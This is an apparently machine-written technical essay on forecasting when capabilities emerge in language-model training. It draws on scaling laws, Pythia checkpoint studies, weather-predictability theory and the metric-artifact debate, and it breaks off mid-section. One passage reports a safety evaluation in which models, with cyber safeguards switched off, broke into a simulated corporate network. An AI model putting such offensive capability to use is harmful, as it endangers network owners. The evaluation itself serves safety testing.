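# Intrinsic and practical limits on predicting when capabilities emerge in AI training

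## Training runs, scaling laws and what it means for a capability to emerge

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large number of examples. Its developers train it and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than programming each skill individually. Most skills improve gradually as developers train larger models on more text, but some appear abruptly. A series of models scores close to zero on a task, and then a larger one does it well. Researchers call this emergence, and they disagree about whether anyone could forecast it. The jumps may be unpredictable in principle, or they may only look unpredictable because people have measured the wrong quantities.

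Simple arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent capability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models, which OpenAI built in 2020, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The score rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That model differed from the smaller GPT-3 models mainly in size.

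A sudden improvement in arithmetic is harmless, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the more worrying example of models that at some scale suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that if capabilities can arrive without any prior signal, a model may move from one class of risk to another before anyone has had the chance to prepare.

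### What happens in a training run

A model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. At the start of a run, the training program sets the weights to random values. A number called the seed determines these values and the order in which the program goes through the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore start from different weights and process the same text in a different order.

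The program then takes a batch, typically hundreds or thousands of passages. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows, so it is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The average loss over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. For instance, a loss of 2.08 means a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

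Next the program calculates, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss on this batch. It then moves all the weights slightly in that direction, using a rule called the optimizer. This completes one step, and the program goes on to the next batch. Each model in Pythia, a public family of small models used in much of the research on emergence, was trained for 143,000 such steps. At the leading companies, this stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

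During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Pythia has 154 of them per run: one at the start, then one at each power of two up to step 512, then one every thousand steps. Someone who studies the run afterwards can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints.

All this is pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then change the weights further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training program rewards those that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages. The pretraining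 loss does not reflect those gains, because it describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### The scaling law

Pretraining loss is the great success story of forecasting in this field. In its basic form the scaling law is

L(C) = L_inf + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the compute a run uses and L(C) is the pretraining loss at the end of it. L_inf is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since perfect knowledge of the language still leaves some doubt about which word a writer will choose next. The other term is the part of the loss that compute can still remove. The constant a sets its size and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11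 per cent. The next tenfold increase would cut what is left by the same percentage.

To use the law, a developer trains several small models, fits the three constants to their losses, and predicts the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. This works only if the developer keeps the same recipe and increases model size and data in a sensible proportion. Under those conditions, the predictions have a good record. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

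The scaling law forecasts the average loss over all tokens, but a particular skill may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in a hundred thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty. The loss on those tokens falls by about 6.9, but the average falls by only 0.00007, too little to notice on the curve. An abrupt change in a skill can therefore occur while the loss curve stays smooth, and an accurate forecast of the curve may not be enough to predict the skill. Boaz Barak's 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that a developer planning a run might know precisely what the loss will be and still not know which tasks the model will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

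### Three things that people call emergence

The arithmetic result is a jump across model sizes. Each point on the curve is a different finished model, and the forecaster wants to know how large a model must be before the skill appears. That threshold can differ between model families, even on the same task. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply on the same arithmetic test only at about 10^23 training operations, roughly five times as many as GPT-3 needed. Wei and colleagues expect that better data could also lower the threshold.

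Forecasts of this kind have been wrong even about whether a skill will appear at all. Given a single worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and suggested trying a different design at a comparable size. But greater scale was enough for Google's later model, PaLM, to beat guessing with broadly the same design as GPT-3. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

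Abrupt change also happens within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the Pythia checkpoints on a small repetition task, in which a sequence of numbers starts to repeat and the model has to predict the next number. The probability a model assigns to the right answer stays very small for a long stretch, called the plateau, and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. The onset is the step at which this probability first passes a chosen threshold. It varies with the seed, and some of the smaller models never reach it.

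Baherwani and colleagues also found that larger models reach the onset earlier on average, which suggests how jumps within runs could produce a jump across model sizes. Every Pythia run stops at step 143,000. If the pattern holds, runs of small models will tend to stop before the onset and runs of large models after it, so someone who compares only the finished models will see a skill that appears suddenly at a certain size. This is an inference from a few simple tasks, and nobody has shown that it explains GPT-3's arithmetic.

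The public mostly sees capabilities jump between released models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has real security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off. This jump can't be read as a sharp rise on a scaling curve, because there is no single quantity to put on the horizontal axis. Two releases can differ in data, algorithms and reinforcement learning as well as compute.

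Loss can change pace abruptly when it is plotted against time instead of compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots 13 of these models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This change in pace does not contradict the scaling law, because the formula does not determine how much compute a company will use for its next release or how good its training recipe will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress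 over that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

### The 2022 definition

The usual definition of emergence compares only models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took the idea from a 2022 essay by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different", about how changes in quantity bring about changes in kind. CSET notes that the definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, both of which Wei and colleagues clearly intend. They present unpredictability as a consequence, writing that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models".

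Including unpredictability in the definition of emergence is awkward because it settles by definition whether emergence can be predicted. It also means that if someone found a way to forecast three-digit addition from small models, the ability would stop being emergent, although its curve would look exactly as it did before. It is clearer to use "emergence" to mean only that a skill appears abruptly after little visible progress, and to investigate separately whether it can be predicted.

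Researchers disagree even about whether capabilities emerge abruptly. Some think the jumps are real changes in what models can do. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until pretraining loss falls below a threshold shared by all of those tasks. Others think the jumps are artifacts of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), argued that all-or-nothing scores make smooth improvement look abrupt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer score should still count as emergent.

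### What the forecaster is allowed to know

The claim in the 2022 definition is about a forecaster who has seen only smaller models. Forecasters could have other information, and what counts as unpredictable depends on what they have.

A forecaster who has results only from smaller runs is like a company deciding whether to pay for a large run. Both can only extrapolate from the smaller runs, which is the purpose of scaling laws.

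A training recipe specifies the model's design, the data, the batch size and everything else about a planned run except its random choices, which are set by the seed. Someone who knows the recipe but not the seed can at best forecast a range of outcomes and their probabilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained thirty small models on an artificial language, using one recipe and thirty seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in the text. An equation from earlier research predicts this onset from the recipe, so it gives the same prediction for all thirty models. The actual onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Even a theory that described this spread exactly could not predict from the recipe alone which model would learn the skill first.

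A checkpoint lets the forecaster examine the model's internals during training. In Howe's models, an internal pattern that the skill builds on formed first, and its timing predicted when the skill would emerge in each run, a median of 975 steps in advance. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) describes a much earlier forecast, based on a single internal reading at step 512 of the Pythia runs, 0.36 per cent of the way through training, when the skill was still at its baseline. On six models not used to fit the rule, the median error was 12.8 per cent. These results are striking, but they come from small models and from skills whose precursor researchers already knew to look for.

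Full deterministic replay requires the code, the data in order, the seed, and hardware that performs the same operations in the same order. The hardware condition takes some care because chips add numbers in parallel, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Since the same operations on the same starting numbers always give the same results, a forecaster who meets these conditions can repeat the whole training run and find exactly when each capability emerges. This is nearly useless as a forecast, because the replay needs as much compute as the original run and takes just as long on the same hardware.

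Whether emergence is unpredictable in principle depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who can replay a run can predict everything about it, but no theory, however good, is enough to predict the exact onset in any one of Howe's runs from the recipe alone. Confusion on this point may lie behind a disagreement in the recent literature. *The Kinetics of Training* contrasts its forecasts with the work of Lavie and colleagues, to whom it attributes the conclusion that emergence is intrinsically unpredictable in standard attention, the mechanism by which these models relate tokens to one another. Yet the theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* works out which attention pattern a given amount of training data favours in a one-layer network, without using measurements from a run in progress. A forecaster with that theory might see no warning of a jump whose timing another forecaster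 could predict fairly well from a checkpoint at step 512.

The question also has to limit the compute used for forecasting, because otherwise replaying the training run would always be the best method. A developer needs to know how far ahead a forecaster can beat a guess from base rates, using a stated set of information and a small fraction of the run's compute.

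## Intrinsic and practical predictability, and how forecast errors grow

Meteorologists have for decades distinguished what can never be forecast from what cannot be forecast yet. Their terms, intrinsic and practical predictability, go back to Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who helped found chaos theory. Melhauser and Zhang (2012), in *Practical and Intrinsic Predictability of Severe and Convective Weather at the Mesoscales*, define practical predictability as "the ability to predict based on the procedures currently available" and intrinsic predictability as "the extent to which prediction is possible if an optimum procedure is used".

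Ying and Zhang later offered a definition that explains what "optimum" means, and *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adopts it. Intrinsic predictability is the ability to predict with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, and practical predictability is the ability to predict with realistic errors in both. The word "nearly" is essential because intrinsic predictability concerns what happens when a tiny error remains. The equations of the atmosphere are deterministic, so a perfect model started from a perfect measurement would never go wrong.

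Forecast errors can arise because the forecaster measured the initial state wrongly, the model misrepresents the system, or the system itself enlarges existing errors. All three contributed when a snowstorm surprised American forecasters in January 2000. According to the research that Melhauser and Zhang review, the forecasts failed because the models' grids were too coarse, the software handled a few key balloon measurements badly, and the initial state contained ordinary errors. Those are practical limits, but when researchers added tiny errors to simulations of the same storm, the forecasts also diverged substantially within 24 to 36 hours.

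Melhauser and Zhang studied a line of thunderstorms that crossed Nebraska and Iowa in June 2003. They ran 40 forecasts whose starting states differed by no more than realistic measurement error. Some produced the long, bowed line of storms that occurred, while others produced only scattered storms. They then reduced the differences to nearly a tenth of typical measurement error. They concluded that better data might improve the forecast, but that the real storm could have been close to a bifurcation, a point at which a tiny difference decides which of two courses the weather takes.

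### Exponential growth

In the simplest account of error growth, the system multiplies the error at a constant rate g. An initial error e0 becomes, after time t,

e(t) = e0·exp(g·t)

The growth stops when the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two randomly chosen days from the same season differ from each other. The error has then saturated, at a level e_max, and the forecast is no better than a guess from the climate record. Setting e(T) equal to e_max and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

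T = (1/g)·ln(e_max/e0)

Suppose that the initial error is 1 per cent of saturation and doubles every two days. It saturates after log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings, so the forecast horizon is about 13 days. Each halving of the initial error extends the horizon by only two days. Doubling the horizon therefore requires cutting the error a hundredfold, and adding another 13 days requires a further hundredfold cut.

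*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes an example from Lorenz. If errors double every four days, an initial error of 1°C grows to 4°C in eight days, which is tolerable, and to 32°C in twenty days, which makes the forecast useless.

This is ordinary chaos, as in Lorenz's three-equation model from 1963. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, stresses that such a model can be predicted as far ahead as one likes if the initial error is small enough. Intrinsic predictability, as defined, therefore has no fixed value for such a system, because it depends on how close to perfect the initial measurement is.

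### Errors that climb from small scales to large

Errors in atmospheric forecasts grow at different rates at different scales. The atmosphere contains weather systems a thousand kilometres across, clouds inside those systems, and turbulent eddies inside and below the clouds. Palmer recounts Lorenz's observation that errors in the position and strength of the large systems double in about three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, worked out what follows if errors spread from the small motions to the large ones.

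The argument starts from the way a fluid's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and let the energy at wavenumber k be proportional to k^(−n). The typical speed v of eddies near that size then satisfies v² ∝ k·k^(−n). An eddy's turnover time, roughly the time it takes to rotate once, is its size divided by its speed:

τ(k) ∝ 1/(k·v) ∝ k^((n−3)/2)

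*Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives the same formula. Lorenz assumed that an error takes one turnover time to spread between eddies of one size and eddies twice as large.

For fully developed three-dimensional turbulence, n is 5/3, so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of eddy size doubles k and multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies have turnover time τ_L, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the top after

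T = τ_L·(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ_L/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7·τ_L

The first three terms add up to 2.03 and the first six to 2.53. All the later terms together add only 0.17. Measuring ever smaller eddies only adds more of these later terms, so the horizon stays below 2.7 turnover times however good the instruments become.

Palmer gives a simpler account, in which errors grow twice as fast each time the eddy size halves. If a model's forecasts are useful for 7 days, halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days and halving it again adds 1.75, so the total never passes 14 days.

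Whether the sum is finite depends on whether turnover times shrink as eddies get smaller. If n is 3, the exponent in the formula is zero and eddies of every size have the same turnover time. Each halving of scale then adds a full τ_L, so the sum grows without limit. Durran, Weyn and Gingrich (2017) state in *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth* that the sum is finite only when n is less than 3.

Errors in large-scale motions can matter as well as tiny disturbances such as butterflies. Weyn and Durran (2017) point out that Lorenz never said the initial errors had to be small in scale. Durran and colleagues find that in Lorenz's model a slight error in the large motions spreads rapidly to the smallest ones, then spreads back to larger scales as if it had started there. A weaker error starts growing back from smaller eddies, which change faster, so weakening it further extends the forecast very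 little.

A separate line of work reaches a finite horizon without Lorenz's model. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, measured how fast errors of different sizes grow in turbulence and found that the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Writing the rate as A/e² gives de/dt = A/e, and integrating from e0 to e_max gives

T = (e_max² − e0²)/(2A)

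With e0 at 1 per cent of e_max, this horizon is 99.99 per cent of the longest possible one. The rule holds only while the error is larger than the fluctuations of the smallest active eddies. Below that size, errors in a real fluid grow exponentially, so reducing e0 further always lengthens the horizon. The extra time is negligible, though, because the errors grow at the rate of the fastest eddies.

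Palmer calls the limit singular. Any error at all, however small, leaves a finite horizon, and only an error of exactly zero removes it.

### Dry storms and moist storms

In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*, Sun and Zhang (2016) produced both kinds of error growth in one weather model. They simulated an idealised mid-latitude storm system, added a small error partway through its life, and compared the disturbed and undisturbed runs 36 hours later. They used a moist version, in which water vapour could condense and release the heat that drives thunderstorms, and a dry version with that heating switched off.

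In the dry storms, the final error was proportional to the initial error. When Sun and Zhang gave a large-scale initial error 10 or 100 times as much energy, the final error also had about 10 or 100 times as much. Exponential growth produces this pattern because it multiplies every error by the same factor.

In the moist storms, ten times the initial error energy produced only about 1.5 times the final error energy. In a separate test that started from random noise, cutting the noise's energy to a tenth left the final error almost unchanged, because the smaller error grew much faster in the first few hours and caught up. Sun and Zhang also measured how the energy was spread across scales. The exponent n was about 3 in the dry storms, and in the moist ones it fell to about 5/3 at wavelengths below roughly 400 kilometres. Lorenz's argument predicts an unlimited horizon when n is 3 and a limited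 one when n is 5/3.

When initial errors were as large as those in operational forecasts, however, even the moist storms behaved much like the dry ones at large scales. Reducing errors of that size still improves the forecast substantially. Returns diminish only once measurements are already very good, so an intrinsic limit can exist without being what limits today's forecasts. Sun and Zhang started their forecasts when the storm was mature and its large-scale growth was about to slow, and they acknowledge that this may have made the thunderstorms look more important than they usually are.

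### How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question for the whole globe. They used the forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with a 9-kilometre grid. From each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day forecasts whose initial states differed by realistic measurement error. They then ran ten more with differences a tenth as large, a precision they doubt measurement will ever reach. Because all the runs used the same model, model error caused none of the disagreement between them.

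With realistic initial errors, the forecasts in a set became as different from one another as random weather states after about 10 to 12 days. With initial errors a tenth as large, that took 14 to 15 days. One forecast with the smaller initial errors, made fifteen days ahead for 8 January 2016, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, but northern Europe had a severe cold spell and the United States was near normal.

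The gain of three to five days is less than exponential growth would give. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's error would buy about two days. A tenfold cut is 3.3 halvings, so at that rate it should buy more than six. They describe the shortfall with a growth equation:

dε/dt = (a·ε + b)·(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error variance as a fraction of its saturated value, and the factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error approaches saturation. The constant a is the exponential growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small motions add new error to them. When a·ε is much larger than b, growth is nearly exponential and better measurements improve the forecast. When a·ε is much smaller than b, the error grows at a rate of about b regardless of its size, so further precision helps very little. Zhang and colleagues calculated the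 curve for an initial ε of 10^(−10) and found that this precision extended the forecast by hours at most, perhaps only minutes.

They had enough computing power for only one pair of runs on a different model, an American one with a 3-kilometre grid, where errors grew at a similar pace. The horizon also depends on the size of the motions being forecast. It was under 3 days for motions smaller than 200 kilometres and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 kilometres.

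Individual thunderstorms have much shorter prediction horizons. Durran and colleagues simulated them with small errors in the moisture near the ground, then repeated the simulations with errors one-fifth and one-twenty-fifth as large. The first fivefold reduction delayed the loss of predictability from 290 to 340 minutes, and the second delayed it by only another 20 minutes.

All these horizons apply to the weather at a particular time. Averages and slow patterns are easier to predict. ECMWF reports that its 2013 forecasts of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain, had skill up to about 27 days ahead, and that it can forecast the sea temperatures linked to El Niño months in advance. These forecasts give probabilities based on many model runs.

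### The dispute over two weeks

Bo-Wen Shen, Roger Pielke and colleagues argue that the models do not show a two-week limit on weather prediction, although many meteorologists credit Lorenz with showing one. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the figure to a 1966 report by a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The committee had contradictory results from three early models of the global atmosphere. Errors did not grow at all in one, doubled every ten days in another, and doubled every five days in the third. The five-day figure became generally accepted, and it made two-week forecasts seem borderline feasible. Errors grew faster in later models, doubling in about three days by 1970 and in 2.0 to 2.5 days in ECMWF's model of the early 1980s.

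The critics also fault both of Lorenz's models. The 1963 model implies that predictability has a limit but doesn't establish how long it is. The 1969 model leaves out friction and the process that drives mid-latitude storms, and its equations are linear, with saturation assumed. Its results are also sensitive to the energy spectrum. When Lorenz changed the spectrum in 1984, predictability at scales of about 625 to 1,250 kilometres rose from roughly one day to four. Shen and colleagues also cite promising 30-day simulations as a reason to doubt the two-week figure.

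They appear to be right about the history. Lorenz (1975) made a similar point, writing that the theory which guarantees the eventual decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay". But the case for a limit of about two weeks no longer depends on those models. Zhang and colleagues used a full weather model with friction, storms and moisture, and Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran a similar experiment with another full model. Even the 1969 model performs better than its omissions suggest. When Durran and colleagues gave it initial errors of about 1 per cent at every scale, the errors grew much as they do in a set of 100 detailed forecasts of snowstorms on the American east coast.

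In a letter to Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that air friction wipes out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat before it can spread. Palmer (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replies that this reasoning is heuristic too, that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the butterfly effect, and that recent work on turbulence suggests sensitivity even to the motion of single molecules. The two-week estimate doesn't depend on who is right, because thunderstorms produce plenty of small-scale error.

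The existence of a limit is more certain than its value. Craig and Selz think forecasts could gain another week, about twice the lower end of the range from Zhang and colleagues. All such estimates come from simulations. Anderson and Hubeny (1997), in *A reexamination of methods for evaluating the predictability of the atmosphere*, warn that the errors researchers add may put a model into a state the real atmosphere never reaches, which can make errors appear to grow too slowly or too quickly.

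A model can also fail to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Palmer describes an experiment in which Selz and Craig divided the initial error by 1,000. The small-scale errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in an AI weather model trained on past weather. Anyone who used that AI model to measure how far ahead weather can be predicted would have greatly overestimated how much more precise initial conditions extend the forecast.

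### A test of the limit

The weather experiments suggest a test that works for any forecast. The forecaster improves the measurement by a fixed factor, sees how much further ahead the forecast stays useful, then repeats both steps with the same factor. Every case in the table starts with a horizon of 13.3 days and an error at 1 per cent of saturation, except the first row, which has a steady drift instead of that error.

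| How the error grows | Horizon | Gain from halving the measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount s per day, with s proportional to the measurement error | e_max/s | 13.3 days |
| By a fixed percentage per day | (1/g)·ln(e_max/e0) | 2 days |
| Faster the smaller it is, at the rate A/e² | (e_max² − e0²)/(2A) | Under 2 minutes |

A clock that gains one second a day illustrates the first row. It will be a minute wrong after 60 days, while a clock that gains half a second a day will take 120. The horizon lengthens in proportion to precision, so the limit is purely practical. In the second row, the horizon lengthens logarithmically. Each halving of the initial error extends it by the same amount of time, so it has no upper limit, but extending it further soon requires impractical precision. In the third row, the horizon cannot be extended beyond a finite limit, however small the initial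 error.

A single improvement is not enough to tell the last two rows apart. In the thunderstorm simulations, the shrinking gains showed only after a second equal cut, when the gain fell from 50 minutes to 20. The forecaster must also improve the measurement that is limiting the forecast. More detail about small eddies helps little while errors in the large motions dominate, and that failure is not evidence of an intrinsic limit. Steady gains so far also don't guarantee that the next improvement will help as much, as the moist storms showed.

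### Where training differs from weather

Applying this test to AI training is an analogy, and it fails in several places. The discussion of those places below is based on reasoning about how training works, not on measurements.

A developer who meets the conditions for deterministic replay can repeat a training run exactly, then repeat it again with one weight changed. Meteorologists can't rerun the real atmosphere with a small change, so they do it in a model, and their results depend on the model's accuracy. The strongest doubts about the two-week figure concern the models behind it, so they would not apply to an experiment on a real training run.

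A checkpoint also captures the full state of a run if it includes the weights, the optimizer's stored values and the position in the data. A forecaster who has such a checkpoint has no initial-state error. But nobody has a general method for working out later skills from those weights with less compute than it would take to continue the run. In weather scientists' terms, this is model error and therefore a practical limit.

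A forecaster may also have the checkpoint but not know the order of the remaining data. Each batch then adds a small difference the forecaster could not foresee, much like the effect of thunderstorms that the constant b represents in Zhang and colleagues' equation. If training amplifies those differences, the horizon could be finite even though the forecaster knew the starting state exactly.

Training also settles down, whereas the sun keeps driving the atmosphere and creating new instabilities that make errors grow. Developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end of a run, and the loss levels off. Small differences between two runs may therefore fade, which would make late training easier to forecast than early training. They may also become permanent, if a small early difference leads one run towards a skill and the other away from it. Weather differences do not become permanent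 in this way, because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of states after a storm that forecasters missed has passed. Only perturbation experiments on neural networks can establish whether differences between runs fade or become permanent, and at what stage of training.

Forecasts across model sizes fit the weather analogy least well. Their error comes from extending a fitted curve beyond its data. It does not grow from an initial error, because a small model is not an earlier state of a large one. We can still test whether better data extends the forecast horizon, but the data would come from more small runs or more precise scores instead of better weather stations, and the horizon would be measured in compute instead of days.

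## How scoring hides progress, and how to measure a skill before it shows

More precise scores can extend a forecast because the usual scores discard most of what a weak model gets right. A typical arithmetic test gives a point only if every digit of the answer is correct, so a model that gets four digits out of five right scores the same as one that gets none right.

Suppose that an answer is n tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^n. For n = 20, this gives:

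| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Loss per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The chance of a perfect answer barely rises as the model goes from ten wrong tokens per answer to four, then rises steeply as the errors fall further. A plot of that chance alone shows a plateau and then a jump, even though the model improved throughout.

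The same arithmetic works across model sizes. If the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (N0/N)^a, where N0 and a are constants, the chance of a perfect answer is

exp(−n·(N0/N)^a)

The onset for an n-token answer therefore comes at models n^(1/a) times larger than the onset for a one-token answer. With a = 0.5, a model needs 400 times as many parameters to reach a given accuracy on 20-token answers as on one-token answers. In this idealised case, a forecaster could work out the onset for long answers from small models' results on short ones.

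Small tests make the jump look sharper because they often can't distinguish a model with a little skill from one with none. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. The tester would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

### The argument that emergence is a mirage

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning to challenge the idea of emergence. They asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth.

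They also kept the exact-answer score and generated more test problems. Every model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts. Apparent jumps also occur because there are few large models to test. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were publicly available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query some models, so they examined those models' published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. They found signs of emergence on at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed by hand. Some of the jumps may also have been due to chance, because there were so many combinations of task, metric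 and model family.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. In a family of small image networks, the error in reconstructing pictures fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers instead scored each network by how many pictures it reconstructed to within a fixed error, the score jumped.

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump and that it probably created some of the famous ones. They don't show that it created all of them, and the paper explicitly allows that some emergence may be real. Schaeffer made a bolder claim in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of human-level general AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

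A smooth score may also be the wrong one to forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, object that in many practical and policy settings people care about an all-or-nothing outcome. For example, an attack on a computer network either gets in or fails, and a defender gains little from knowing that it was 95 per cent correct. The forecaster has to convert the smooth score back into a success rate, which enlarges errors. If the forecast probability of getting each token right is 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the forecast success rate for a 20-token answer is 12 per cent, while the actual rate is 36 per cent.

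### Plateaus that survive a change of score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found plateaus that remained under a smoother score. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss.

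On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model scored about as well as guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in English), C-Eval (a similar set in Chinese), GSM8K (school math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, did improve before the threshold, but that improvement is misleading. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of

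(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Lower Brier scores are better, and before the threshold the models scored no better than 0.75. Their scores could have improved just because the models became less confident in their wrong answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is acquiring the skill.

Snell and colleagues also found that the plateaus on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, persisted under a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small models.

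Du's curves bend at the threshold and then rise gradually. This rise is as hard to predict by extrapolation as a vertical jump, because the flat line before it, at the level of guessing, doesn't show where it will end. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to these models. Loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides text into tokens, so another developer could not look up the threshold in advance.

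### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

The p^n argument doesn't cover multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a single letter. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting scores on such questions to the incorrect answer choices.

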